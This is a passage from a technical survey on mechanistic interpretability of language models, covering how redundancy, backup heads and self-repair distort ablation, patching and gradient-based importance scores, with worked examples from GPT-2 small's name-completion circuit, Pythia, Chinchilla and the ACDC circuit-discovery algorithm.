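Removing either group of heads lowers the logit difference by slightly less than the sum of its heads' individual effects, while removing both groups lowers it by almost twice the sum for all eleven heads. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so the redundancy is between the groups, not within them. Disabling only the three name movers together would therefore not reveal it. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the logit difference, so other parts of the model also support the right name.

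Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group adds directly to the logit difference before and after the name movers are removed:

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups replace 1.11 of the lost 2.52 and the other heads replace 1.17, so the backups provide only about half of the compensation from attention heads. Their share still matters, because the logit difference fell by a further 0.57 when the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond.

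The other 133 heads include the two negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined how these two heads respond to losing the name movers' signal. Normally they attend more to "Mary" than to "John". When the researchers replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with one from a three-name prompt, the difference in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The negative heads suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so removing the name movers also removes much of the suppression of "Mary".

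Two other studies, *ObserverBench* (2026) and Erramilli's *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), removed whole groups and reproduced the known backup behaviour. *Mechanistic Tomography* also tested which interactions between groups help to predict the effect of new removals. Of three pairs of groups, the name movers and the negative heads had the most useful interaction, ahead of any pair that included the backups.

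### What a removal score contains

Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain why removing one head at a time gives misleading results for so many of these heads. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with a three-name prompt built from the same template. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its output on the paired prompt. They avoided average outputs because no real input produces them. Their method also requires running the model on the paired prompt.

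The comparison for each head uses four runs. Let $Y(r,h)$ be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when the rest of the model receives prompt $r$ and the head's output comes from prompt $h$. For both $r$ and $h$, 1 means the normal prompt and 0 means the three-name prompt.

| Run | Rest of the model | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(1,1)$ | normal | normal |
| $Y(1,0)$ | normal | three-name |
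| $Y(0,1)$ | three-name | normal |
| $Y(0,0)$ | three-name | three-name |

An ordinary removal test starts from the normal run and replaces the head's output, so its score is $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$. A restoration test starts from the three-name run and puts back the head's normal output. Its score is the pure indirect effect,

$$P = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0).$$

The interaction $J$ is the first score minus the second:

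$$J = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

Adding $P$ and $J$ cancels the two runs in which the rest of the model receives the three-name prompt, which gives

$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) = P + J.$$

A removal score is therefore the pure indirect effect plus an interaction with the rest of the model. Adding $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$, the effect of changing the rest of the model while the head stays disabled, gives the whole difference between the two prompts. Experiments can measure the size of each part but can't refute these equations, which hold by definition.

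The terms come from epidemiology, where researchers ask how much of an exposure's effect passes through an intermediate cause. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term expression for what it calls the mediated interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, stress that mediated interaction is distinct from pure mediation, although the two look very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues illustrate interaction in general with a study of a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, a difference that a single figure for alcohol's effect would hide.

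Head 9.9, a name mover, shows how much the interaction can hide. Restoring its normal output in a three-name run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing it from a normal run costs far less:

$$2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294.$$

The head falls from first place by pure indirect effect to twelfth by removal score. Part of the gap probably comes from the negative heads. In the normal run, they lower the logit for "Mary" in response to heads such as 9.9, but a three-name prompt has no "Mary" for them to attend to. The removal score understates what the head can do, but if this explanation is right, the pure indirect effect also overstates what it contributes in normal use.

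Head 9.6, also a name mover, falls from second place to 142nd. Its pure indirect effect is 1.085 and its interaction is −1.558, so removing it improves the answer by 0.473. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in their own data, where disabling 9.6 in the circuit with heads 9.9 and 10.0 already disabled raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### When the interaction is large

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on three things. Let $\delta_h$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_r$ the change in everything that reaches the residual stream by other routes. Then

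$$J = \delta_h^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_r,$$

where $\bar{H}$ measures how sharply the logit difference curves as the residual stream moves between its values in the four runs. The interaction is zero if the head's output doesn't change, if nothing else changes, or if the two changes simply add up in their effect on the answer.

The choice of paired prompt affects how misleading a removal test looks. With three-name prompts, the rankings of heads by removal score and by pure indirect effect had a correlation of 0.509. Swapping the two names instead, which changes the prompt much less, raised the correlation to 0.919. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the paired prompts differ by one word, it was 0.996. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation on three-name prompts was only 0.15.

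Using similar prompts reduces the interaction but doesn't solve the problem. When the names were swapped, none of the four induction heads was in the top 26 of the removal ranking, although one of them, head 5.5, had ranked second with three-name prompts. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so replacing a head's output with its output on the other prompt preserves any signal about the repetition that the two prompts share.

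The same proof raises doubts about some artificial test models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from programs. A method could identify the right parts of such a model by testing them one at a time and still fail on a trained model.

### What each ranking misses

The heads' roles explain most of the disagreement between the two scores. The table gives the lowest and highest average in each group:

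| Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
| Four backups resembling name movers | 0.08 to 0.48 | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Other four backups | −0.36 to 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| S-inhibition | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | −0.14 to 0.02 | 0.07 to 1.06 | 0.06 to 1.08 |
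| Negative name movers | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |

The 26 heads with the highest removal scores include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads. The missing seven are name mover 9.6, four of the backups and both negative heads. The backups that resemble name movers drop the furthest, from between 4th and 12th when ranked by pure indirect effect to between 15th and 128th when ranked by removal score.

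Pure indirect effects recover only 14 of the circuit's 26 heads. They miss eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, as well as S-inhibition head 8.6, which ranks first by removal score but 133rd by pure indirect effect. These heads help other heads find the right name, which they cannot do in a three-name prompt. No name occurs twice in that prompt, and even a perfect signal about where to attend could not lead a name mover to "Mary", because that name is absent.

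Using both lists would recover 23 heads. The remaining three, the two negative heads and backup head 11.2, rank near the bottom of both lists because they harm the answer in the intact model. Ranking heads by the absolute value of their removal scores would put negative head 10.7 first and recover all three, but it would not distinguish them from name mover 9.6, whose removal also improves the answer.

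### Interactions with opposite signs

The interaction $J$ is negative when a head is redundant, because the head matters less while the rest of the model works normally. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also use the cross-component interaction $I(A,B)$ defined earlier, which is positive for redundant parts. In the toy OR network, $J$ is −1 and $I(A,B)$ is +1. In a real model the two also differ in scope, since $J$ compares a head with the rest of the model and $I(A,B)$ compares it with one chosen part.

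The cross-component interactions match the order in which the heads work. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative interaction, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Each head matters less once the other is ablated because both belong to the same chain.

A pair of heads can have a positive value without being redundant. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative head are positive, although the two kinds of head have different functions. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative head 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62. The negative heads do the most harm when the rest of the circuit is successfully promoting "Mary".

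Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a clearer overlap on another GPT-2 small task, completing a span of years with a later year. Disabling the model's second MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and disabling the third lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The original account of that circuit included no tests of combinations, and it described the early MLP layers as a chain, with this pair as the exception.

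### Why removing every head does less damage

Disabling all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while disabling only the circuit's 26 lowered it by 4.75. Disabling only the circuit also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts. This happens because of the masking described in the first section, where the other 118 heads help when the circuit works but push the output toward the wrong name when it is disabled.

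If the intact logit difference is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, a model with every head disabled has almost no preference between the names, because none of its heads carries information about them. A model that has lost only the circuit prefers "John" by about 1.2 logits. Perhaps some of the remaining heads favour repeated words, and "John" occurs twice. Disabling every head doesn't give the lowest possible score, so an experimenter can't assume that removing some heads will do less damage than removing all of them.

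### Do the backups respond?

On one point the 2026 results seem to contradict the original story. If a backup replaces the name movers, removing it should cost more once they have gone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this for each of the eight backups:

| Backup | Effect in the intact model | Change after the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0* | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.1* | +0.110 | +0.017 |
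| 10.6* | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.10* | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.066 |

The asterisks mark the four backups that resemble name movers, and three of these barely changed. The largest change came from 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model and harms the answer there. The three studies measured different things, though:

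| Study | Replacement value | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | average over three-name prompts | each head's direct effect on the logits |
| Gong and colleagues | zero | direct contributions and total effects, mostly for whole groups |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | output on a paired three-name prompt | each head's total effect |

A head's total effect includes the reactions of later heads. After the name movers are removed, a backup head might write more strongly in favour of "Mary", yet removing it too might do no more damage than before because later heads offset more of the loss. Its direct effect would then grow while its total effect stayed the same. Gong and colleagues found that the direct effect of head 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the table above shows that its total effect also increased.

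Wang and colleagues selected the backup heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, and did not require that effect to have grown by a minimum amount. Their threshold was two per cent of the logit difference, or about 0.07. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 have total effects of 0.11 in the intact model, so heads with effects of this size could perhaps pass the threshold without responding to the removal.

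The results agree for the eight backups as a group. Gong and colleagues report that the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 once the name movers were removed. The corresponding averages from the table above are 0.056 and 0.189, but heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four-fifths of that increase. The evidence supports compensation by the group, but it doesn't show that all eight heads take part. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 look more like weak name movers that contribute about the same amount whether or not the main ones work. The largest change was in negative head 10.7, which is outside the group. Its effect went from −1.25 to +0.27, a bigger shift than those of the eight backups combined.

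Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether any head needs to switch on. They gradually changed a signal from its normal value to its value on an opposite prompt, instead of deleting it. A backup head that switches on only after a failure should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough. Of the ten heads in the circuit that their intervention could reach, seven changed in proportion to the signal, giving more support to the answer as it weakened. They call these heads counterweights because the heads already work against the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal only ends that opposition.

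Results from Gong and colleagues fit this reading. They reduced the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, and the average effect of removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost identical, with no sign of a threshold. But each figure is an average over eight heads, so a few heads that switch on abruptly at different points could produce the same steady rise. Measuring each head's direct and total effects at every step would show which heads respond gradually, which switch on abruptly and which don't respond.

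## Self-repair: later layers that compensate for a removal

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network change their output after a component is removed and make up for some of the loss. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 found that self-repair also happens in other models and on ordinary text. Both compared how much a component contributes to the answer with how much the network loses without it.

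### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it contributes straight to the output. The model computes its logits from the final total in the residual stream, so the right answer's logit is the sum of each component's contribution, apart from a rescaling step at the end. The total effect is the effect of ablating the component, including how later components respond.

If nothing later responds, the two effects are equal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the difference:

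$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect} = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3.$$

This assumes that the replacement output adds nothing to the right answer's logit, which is nearly true when it comes from an unrelated text.

The formula gives repair minus any damage the removal causes in later layers. Removing an S-inhibition head, for example, can do far more damage than its direct effect would suggest, because these heads work mainly by steering the name movers. The formula then gives a negative number. When a removal causes both repair and damage in later layers, the formula understates the repair.

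### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Their metric was the logit of the model's own top prediction, relative to the average logit. They disabled one attention layer (all its heads together) or one MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts.

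McGrath et al. (2023) found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer had a smaller effect on the output than the layer's own direct effect. They had expected the removal's effect to be at least as large, because it also deprives later layers of input. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

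The late MLP layers responded differently. In a normal run, several of them lower the logit of the model's top answer, which cancels part of what the attention layers add. Removing an attention layer that promoted the answer made them lower it less, so the logit partly recovered even though these layers had not taken over the removed layer's function.

McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to separate these possibilities. In both, a component normally writes the value $u$. In the first, a later part subtracts whatever the component wrote, so the output is 0 with or without the component. In the second, the later part does nothing while the component works and supplies $u$ when the component is removed, so the output is always $u$. Removing the component has a total effect of 0 in both networks, although only the second outputs $u$. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to compare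 the later part's contribution before and after the removal.

Across all prompts, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in its size. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers subtracting less from the logit, so it is evidence of weaker suppression more than of other heads taking over.

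### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda instead removed individual heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models and ran the models on The Pile, the large text collection used to train Pythia. They averaged the self-repair for each head over the 2% of tokens (words or word fragments) on which the head's direct effect was largest, because most heads contribute noticeably to only a few predictions. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in their later layers.

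The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing it. A head's average repair therefore poorly predicts how removing the head will affect a particular prompt.

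Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that self-repair is incomplete. A few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance seldom changes which ones stand out, though borderline components may be misclassified. This is less reassuring on narrow tasks such as name completion, where single removals hid the importance of name mover 9.6.

### Normalisation and suppression

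Normalisation causes some of the repair, even if no head or neuron responds to the removal. Before computing its logits, a transformer normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. A head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution.

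Suppose the right answer's logit in the earlier example is 10, and the smaller divisor enlarges everything by 2%. If nothing else responded to the removal, the logit would become $(10 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a drop of 0.31. Normalisation would then account for 0.19 of the 0.3 compensation, and later heads and neurons for only 0.11. This final rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can make the damage look smaller but can't by itself change which answer comes first.

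The replacement value affects how often the stream shrinks. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been helping. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no other component in that model receives the output of a last-layer head.

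On average across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda warn against treating this figure as precise, since they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%. The same average could arise if normalisation compensated fully on 30% of the tokens and not at all on the others. In places they describe the 30% as a share of the repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.

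Much of the remaining repair came from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama 7B, the neuron that helped most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect, though which neuron did this varied between texts. Picking the top neurons after the fact can exaggerate their role, because many others shift slightly in both directions and largely cancel out.

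Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, have since accounted for the whole repair on one task. They zeroed the outputs of the ten heads that contribute most to name completion in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the right name's logit and now lowered it less, and 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLP layers combined. That leaves about 0.14, or a seventh of the repair, for normalisation.

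### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough heads from each model to take away a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They repeated the test with the main responding heads held at their normal outputs, much as Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

| Model | Contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Share repaired | Drop with responses blocked |
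|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smaller models did slightly better after losing the heads, so a removal test would have made those heads look useless or harmful. The larger models recovered less than half of the loss. One reason is that they have less suppression to relax. In normal runs, the suppressing heads reduce the logit difference by about 25% in the 410M model but only about 5% in the 12B model.

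The last column shows that the larger models still respond to the damage. Blocking the responses in the 12B model increased the drop from 0.58 to 1.02, which is more than the removed heads had contributed, so some of the responses must have been preventing further damage downstream. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in many heads partly cancel out in the larger models, but they have not tested this.

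Single ablation can still be unreliable in large models, even though they repair less. Gupta and colleagues, using the same selection rule, found 98 heads that retrieve the name in the 410M model and 389 in the 12B model, so each head in the larger model may contribute too little to stand out. Their results also cover only one task. Reducing the precision of the heads' weights, instead of removing the heads, produced a similar trend, with 55% of the lost contribution reaching the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model.

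Models other than language models also show signs of compensation. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a layer made the prediction worse at that point, and later layers restored it, although one of the models usually didn't recover from losing an early layer. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed blocks from an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers. Removing every block of one type lowered accuracy 3.7 to 8.4 times as much as the single removals added together. Scrambled disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so the excess depends on what the blocks compute. They did not measure direct effects, however, so their result could reflect fixed redundancy as well as a response to the damage.

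### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which favours spare copies. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may strengthen it in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would push the model to tolerate such failures. They had no direct evidence for this "natural dropout".

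Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. Once an early head has done a job, later heads with the same ability don't repeat it. If the early head fails, the job is still undone when the stream reaches the later heads, and one of them does it.

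Some experiments fit this account. Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to its input and found that some heads then wrote less, which would happen if heads responded to whether their output was already present. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, and they copy names on the name-completion task when they receive the name movers' input. However, Rushing and Nanda had the impression that self-repair does not occur for previous-token and induction heads. Circuits in which each head depends on a particular earlier head are also hard to reconcile with a series of interchangeable attempts.

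The parts that seem to compensate may instead have been opposing the removed signal all along, as Ahmad and colleagues argue for the name-completion heads. They also tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in steps and measured the response of 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion, 52 of them in the opposite direction to the signal. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between, which is more consistent with a steady response than with a sudden switch.

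This is good evidence about those units, but Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Backups that switch on abruptly could exist among the units they didn't choose. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. This is probably because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion does.

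Ordinary training can produce layers that counteract each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. The more they amplified a layer's output, the more strongly the next layer counteracted it. When they deleted the output, some early layers instead wrote in the direction of the missing signal. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and present by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations and the next one, with more context, removes the wrong ones. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, which does repair itself, so it can't explain every case of self-repair.

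Training on a task can also strengthen repair, even if no components are removed during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of name mover 9.9 grew as GPT-2 small received further training on name completion. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found a related robustness to damaged input. Small transformers they had trained only on clean number sequences could often continue a sequence correctly after some of its numbers were deleted or replaced.

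### Gradient-based importance scores

Researchers often estimate importance from gradients to avoid testing every component by removal, since a single backward pass gives the gradients for all components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two ways the standard version of this method can miss important components.

Self-repair causes similar errors in gradient scores, because a gradient includes the responses of later components. If a later neuron cancels 70% of whatever a head adds, a head that adds 1 gets a gradient score of 0.3, the same as in the removal test. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found another source of self-repair inside the attention head.

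A head gives each earlier position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values at those positions. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If the experimenter removes the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position and the output is still 1. If the experimenter removes the first two scores, all the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0, so this single head behaves like the OR network.

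The gradient misses both scores for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. Edin and colleagues show that the gradient for the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

where $z$ is the output. Raising one score takes weight from the other positions, so the gradient is close to zero if every position with substantial weight carries the same information. Components that help to set the scores then look unimportant as well.

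GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) runs the model normally but changes the gradient calculation in three ways. First, it recomputes the attention weights with a flatter softmax. If the true weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the flatter ones are about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. In this example, the first score's gradient depends on the product of the first and third weights, which becomes about six times larger. Second, GIM treats the normalisation divisor as fixed, so the gradient no longer includes the rescaling of other contributions. Third, it corrects double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

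Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a public benchmark with four language models. On a score for how well the selected circuits preserve the models' performance, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best of the alternatives tested on every task. On a second score, which ignores whether a component helps or harms, it did about as well as existing methods. In separate tests on input words, dropping the flatter softmax usually changed the results much less than dropping either of the other two corrections. Repair does occur within attention heads, but correcting for it probably accounts for only a small part of GIM's advantage.

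GIM also assumes that all the interacting scores change together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is wrong when a disturbance affects only one score, because the small individual effect is then correct.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with single ablation in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had 16 heads and four MLP layers. Ye scored each component by the size of the gradient for its weights, then tested the networks on longer lists than they had seen in training. The gradient and ablation rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting. In the sorting networks, the gradient ranking tended to place first-layer heads (counting layers from zero) higher than single ablation did, and last-layer heads lower.

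Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" if the reverse is true. Removing one bloat from a sorting network lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and removing all of a network's bloats together lowered it by 43.8. The joint loss is 14 times the average single loss. Ye describes it as 14 times the damage that the single results predict, but the ten sorting networks had 35 such heads between them, so simple addition would already give a ratio of about 3.5. The results varied widely between networks. In one, the joint loss was 14 points against an average single loss of 9. In another, removing a bloat alone slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them all lowered it by 73 points.

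Ye treats single ablation as the standard and concludes that gradients overvalue the bloats. The sorting results could equally be evidence against single ablation. When Ye removed the two most extreme components of each kind together, the score fell by an average of 25.4 points for the bloats and 13.9 for the heroes. The gradient ranking had given more weight to the bloats, whose joint removal did more damage.

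## Removing parts and restoring them: AND, OR and additive circuits

Redundancy and self-repair can cause removal tests to miss components. Restoration tests, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues used on the name-completion circuit, find many of these components but miss some that removal tests find.

### The two tests step by step

Both tests need two similar prompts with different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. In a removal test, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves one component's output. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces that component's output with the saved one, lets all later components recompute, and measures how much the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris". A restoration test swaps the prompts. The experimenter saves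 the component's output from the Colosseum run, inserts it into the Louvre run, and measures how much the prediction shifts toward "Rome".

Removal shows whether the clean answer needs the component, and restoration shows whether the component is enough to bring that answer back. In the toy networks from the first section, let both inputs be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Network | Clean run | One input removed | Corrupted run | One input restored |
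|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As before, removal finds both inputs of the AND network and neither input of the OR network. Restoration finds both OR inputs, because restoring either one brings the output back, but neither AND input, because restoring one leaves the other at 0. Both tests find both inputs of the additive network. Restoration also finds the inputs of an OR network with ten inputs, where a removal test would have to disable all ten at once to change the output.

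Restoration finds redundant components only if they are active at the same time. A dormant backup outputs almost nothing in the clean run, because the main component has already performed the task. Copying that output into the corrupted run therefore changes almost nothing.

Restoration also tends to miss the early parts of a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, removal finds the head, the neuron and the representations of both words, but restoration finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean output already reflects what the head did, while restoring only the head leaves the neuron without "Peace". This is why the restoration scores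 in GPT-2 small identified the name movers but missed most of the heads that guide them.

### A greedy search through an OR gate

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. Starting at the model's output and working backwards, ACDC replaces the signal on one edge at a time with its value on the corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge permanently if

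$$D(G\,\|\,H') - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit, $H'$ is that circuit without the edge, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. $D$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they move apart.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a span of years. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types they had described.

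Unlike single ablation, ACDC leaves each deleted edge out for the rest of the search. Suppose it reaches an OR gate with inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$, and removes $A_1$ first. The output stays at 1 because $A_2$ still works, so ACDC deletes $A_1$. Removing $A_2$ as well makes the output fall to 0, so ACDC keeps $A_2$. The final circuit therefore contains only the input that was tested second, and doesn't show that the other exists.

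Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer where two heads each write 1 and an MLP layer computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. ACDC found one of the two heads. A gradient-based ranking adapted from Michel and colleagues found neither, because it scores each head while the other is working.

ACDC's search order is largely arbitrary. By default, it tries higher-numbered heads in a layer before lower-numbered ones, but on one task Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by reversing this. Head numbers are only labels, so when two heads in a layer do the same job, the numbering can determine which one a researcher reports as part of the circuit.

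ACDC's result also depends on the threshold $\tau$. On a task about completing Python documentation, the full model had a logit difference of 0.48. With a threshold of 0.005, ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 edges, and the resulting circuit had a logit difference of 0.58. With a threshold of 0.095, it kept 34 edges, and the logit difference fell to −1.7, meaning the circuit favoured a wrong answer. ACDC compares each deletion with the current circuit, not with the full model, so many deletions that each worsen the score by slightly less than $\tau$ can add up to a large loss.

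*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with a method that ranks edges by gradient, using circuits of the same size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the original accuracy, while the gradient method's kept 2 to 15%. According to the paper, ranking edges independently can select edges that don't connect. The gradient method may also do worse because it loses both branches of some OR gates, which is more damaging than losing one.

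### Faithful but incomplete circuits

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and additive gates, where a gate consists of a receiving component and the edges that feed it. The paper uses this description to explain how a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out part of the mechanism.

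In one of their examples, $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed an AND gate, $A_3$ and $A_4$ feed an OR gate, and the network adds the two gates' outputs. With every input at 1, the full network returns 2.

| Circuit | Output with everything else disabled | Output of the network without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful, and a search that also rewards small size will select it over the full set. But removing it from the network leaves $A_4$ working, so half the output remains. In general, the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and additive edge but only one edge from each OR gate.

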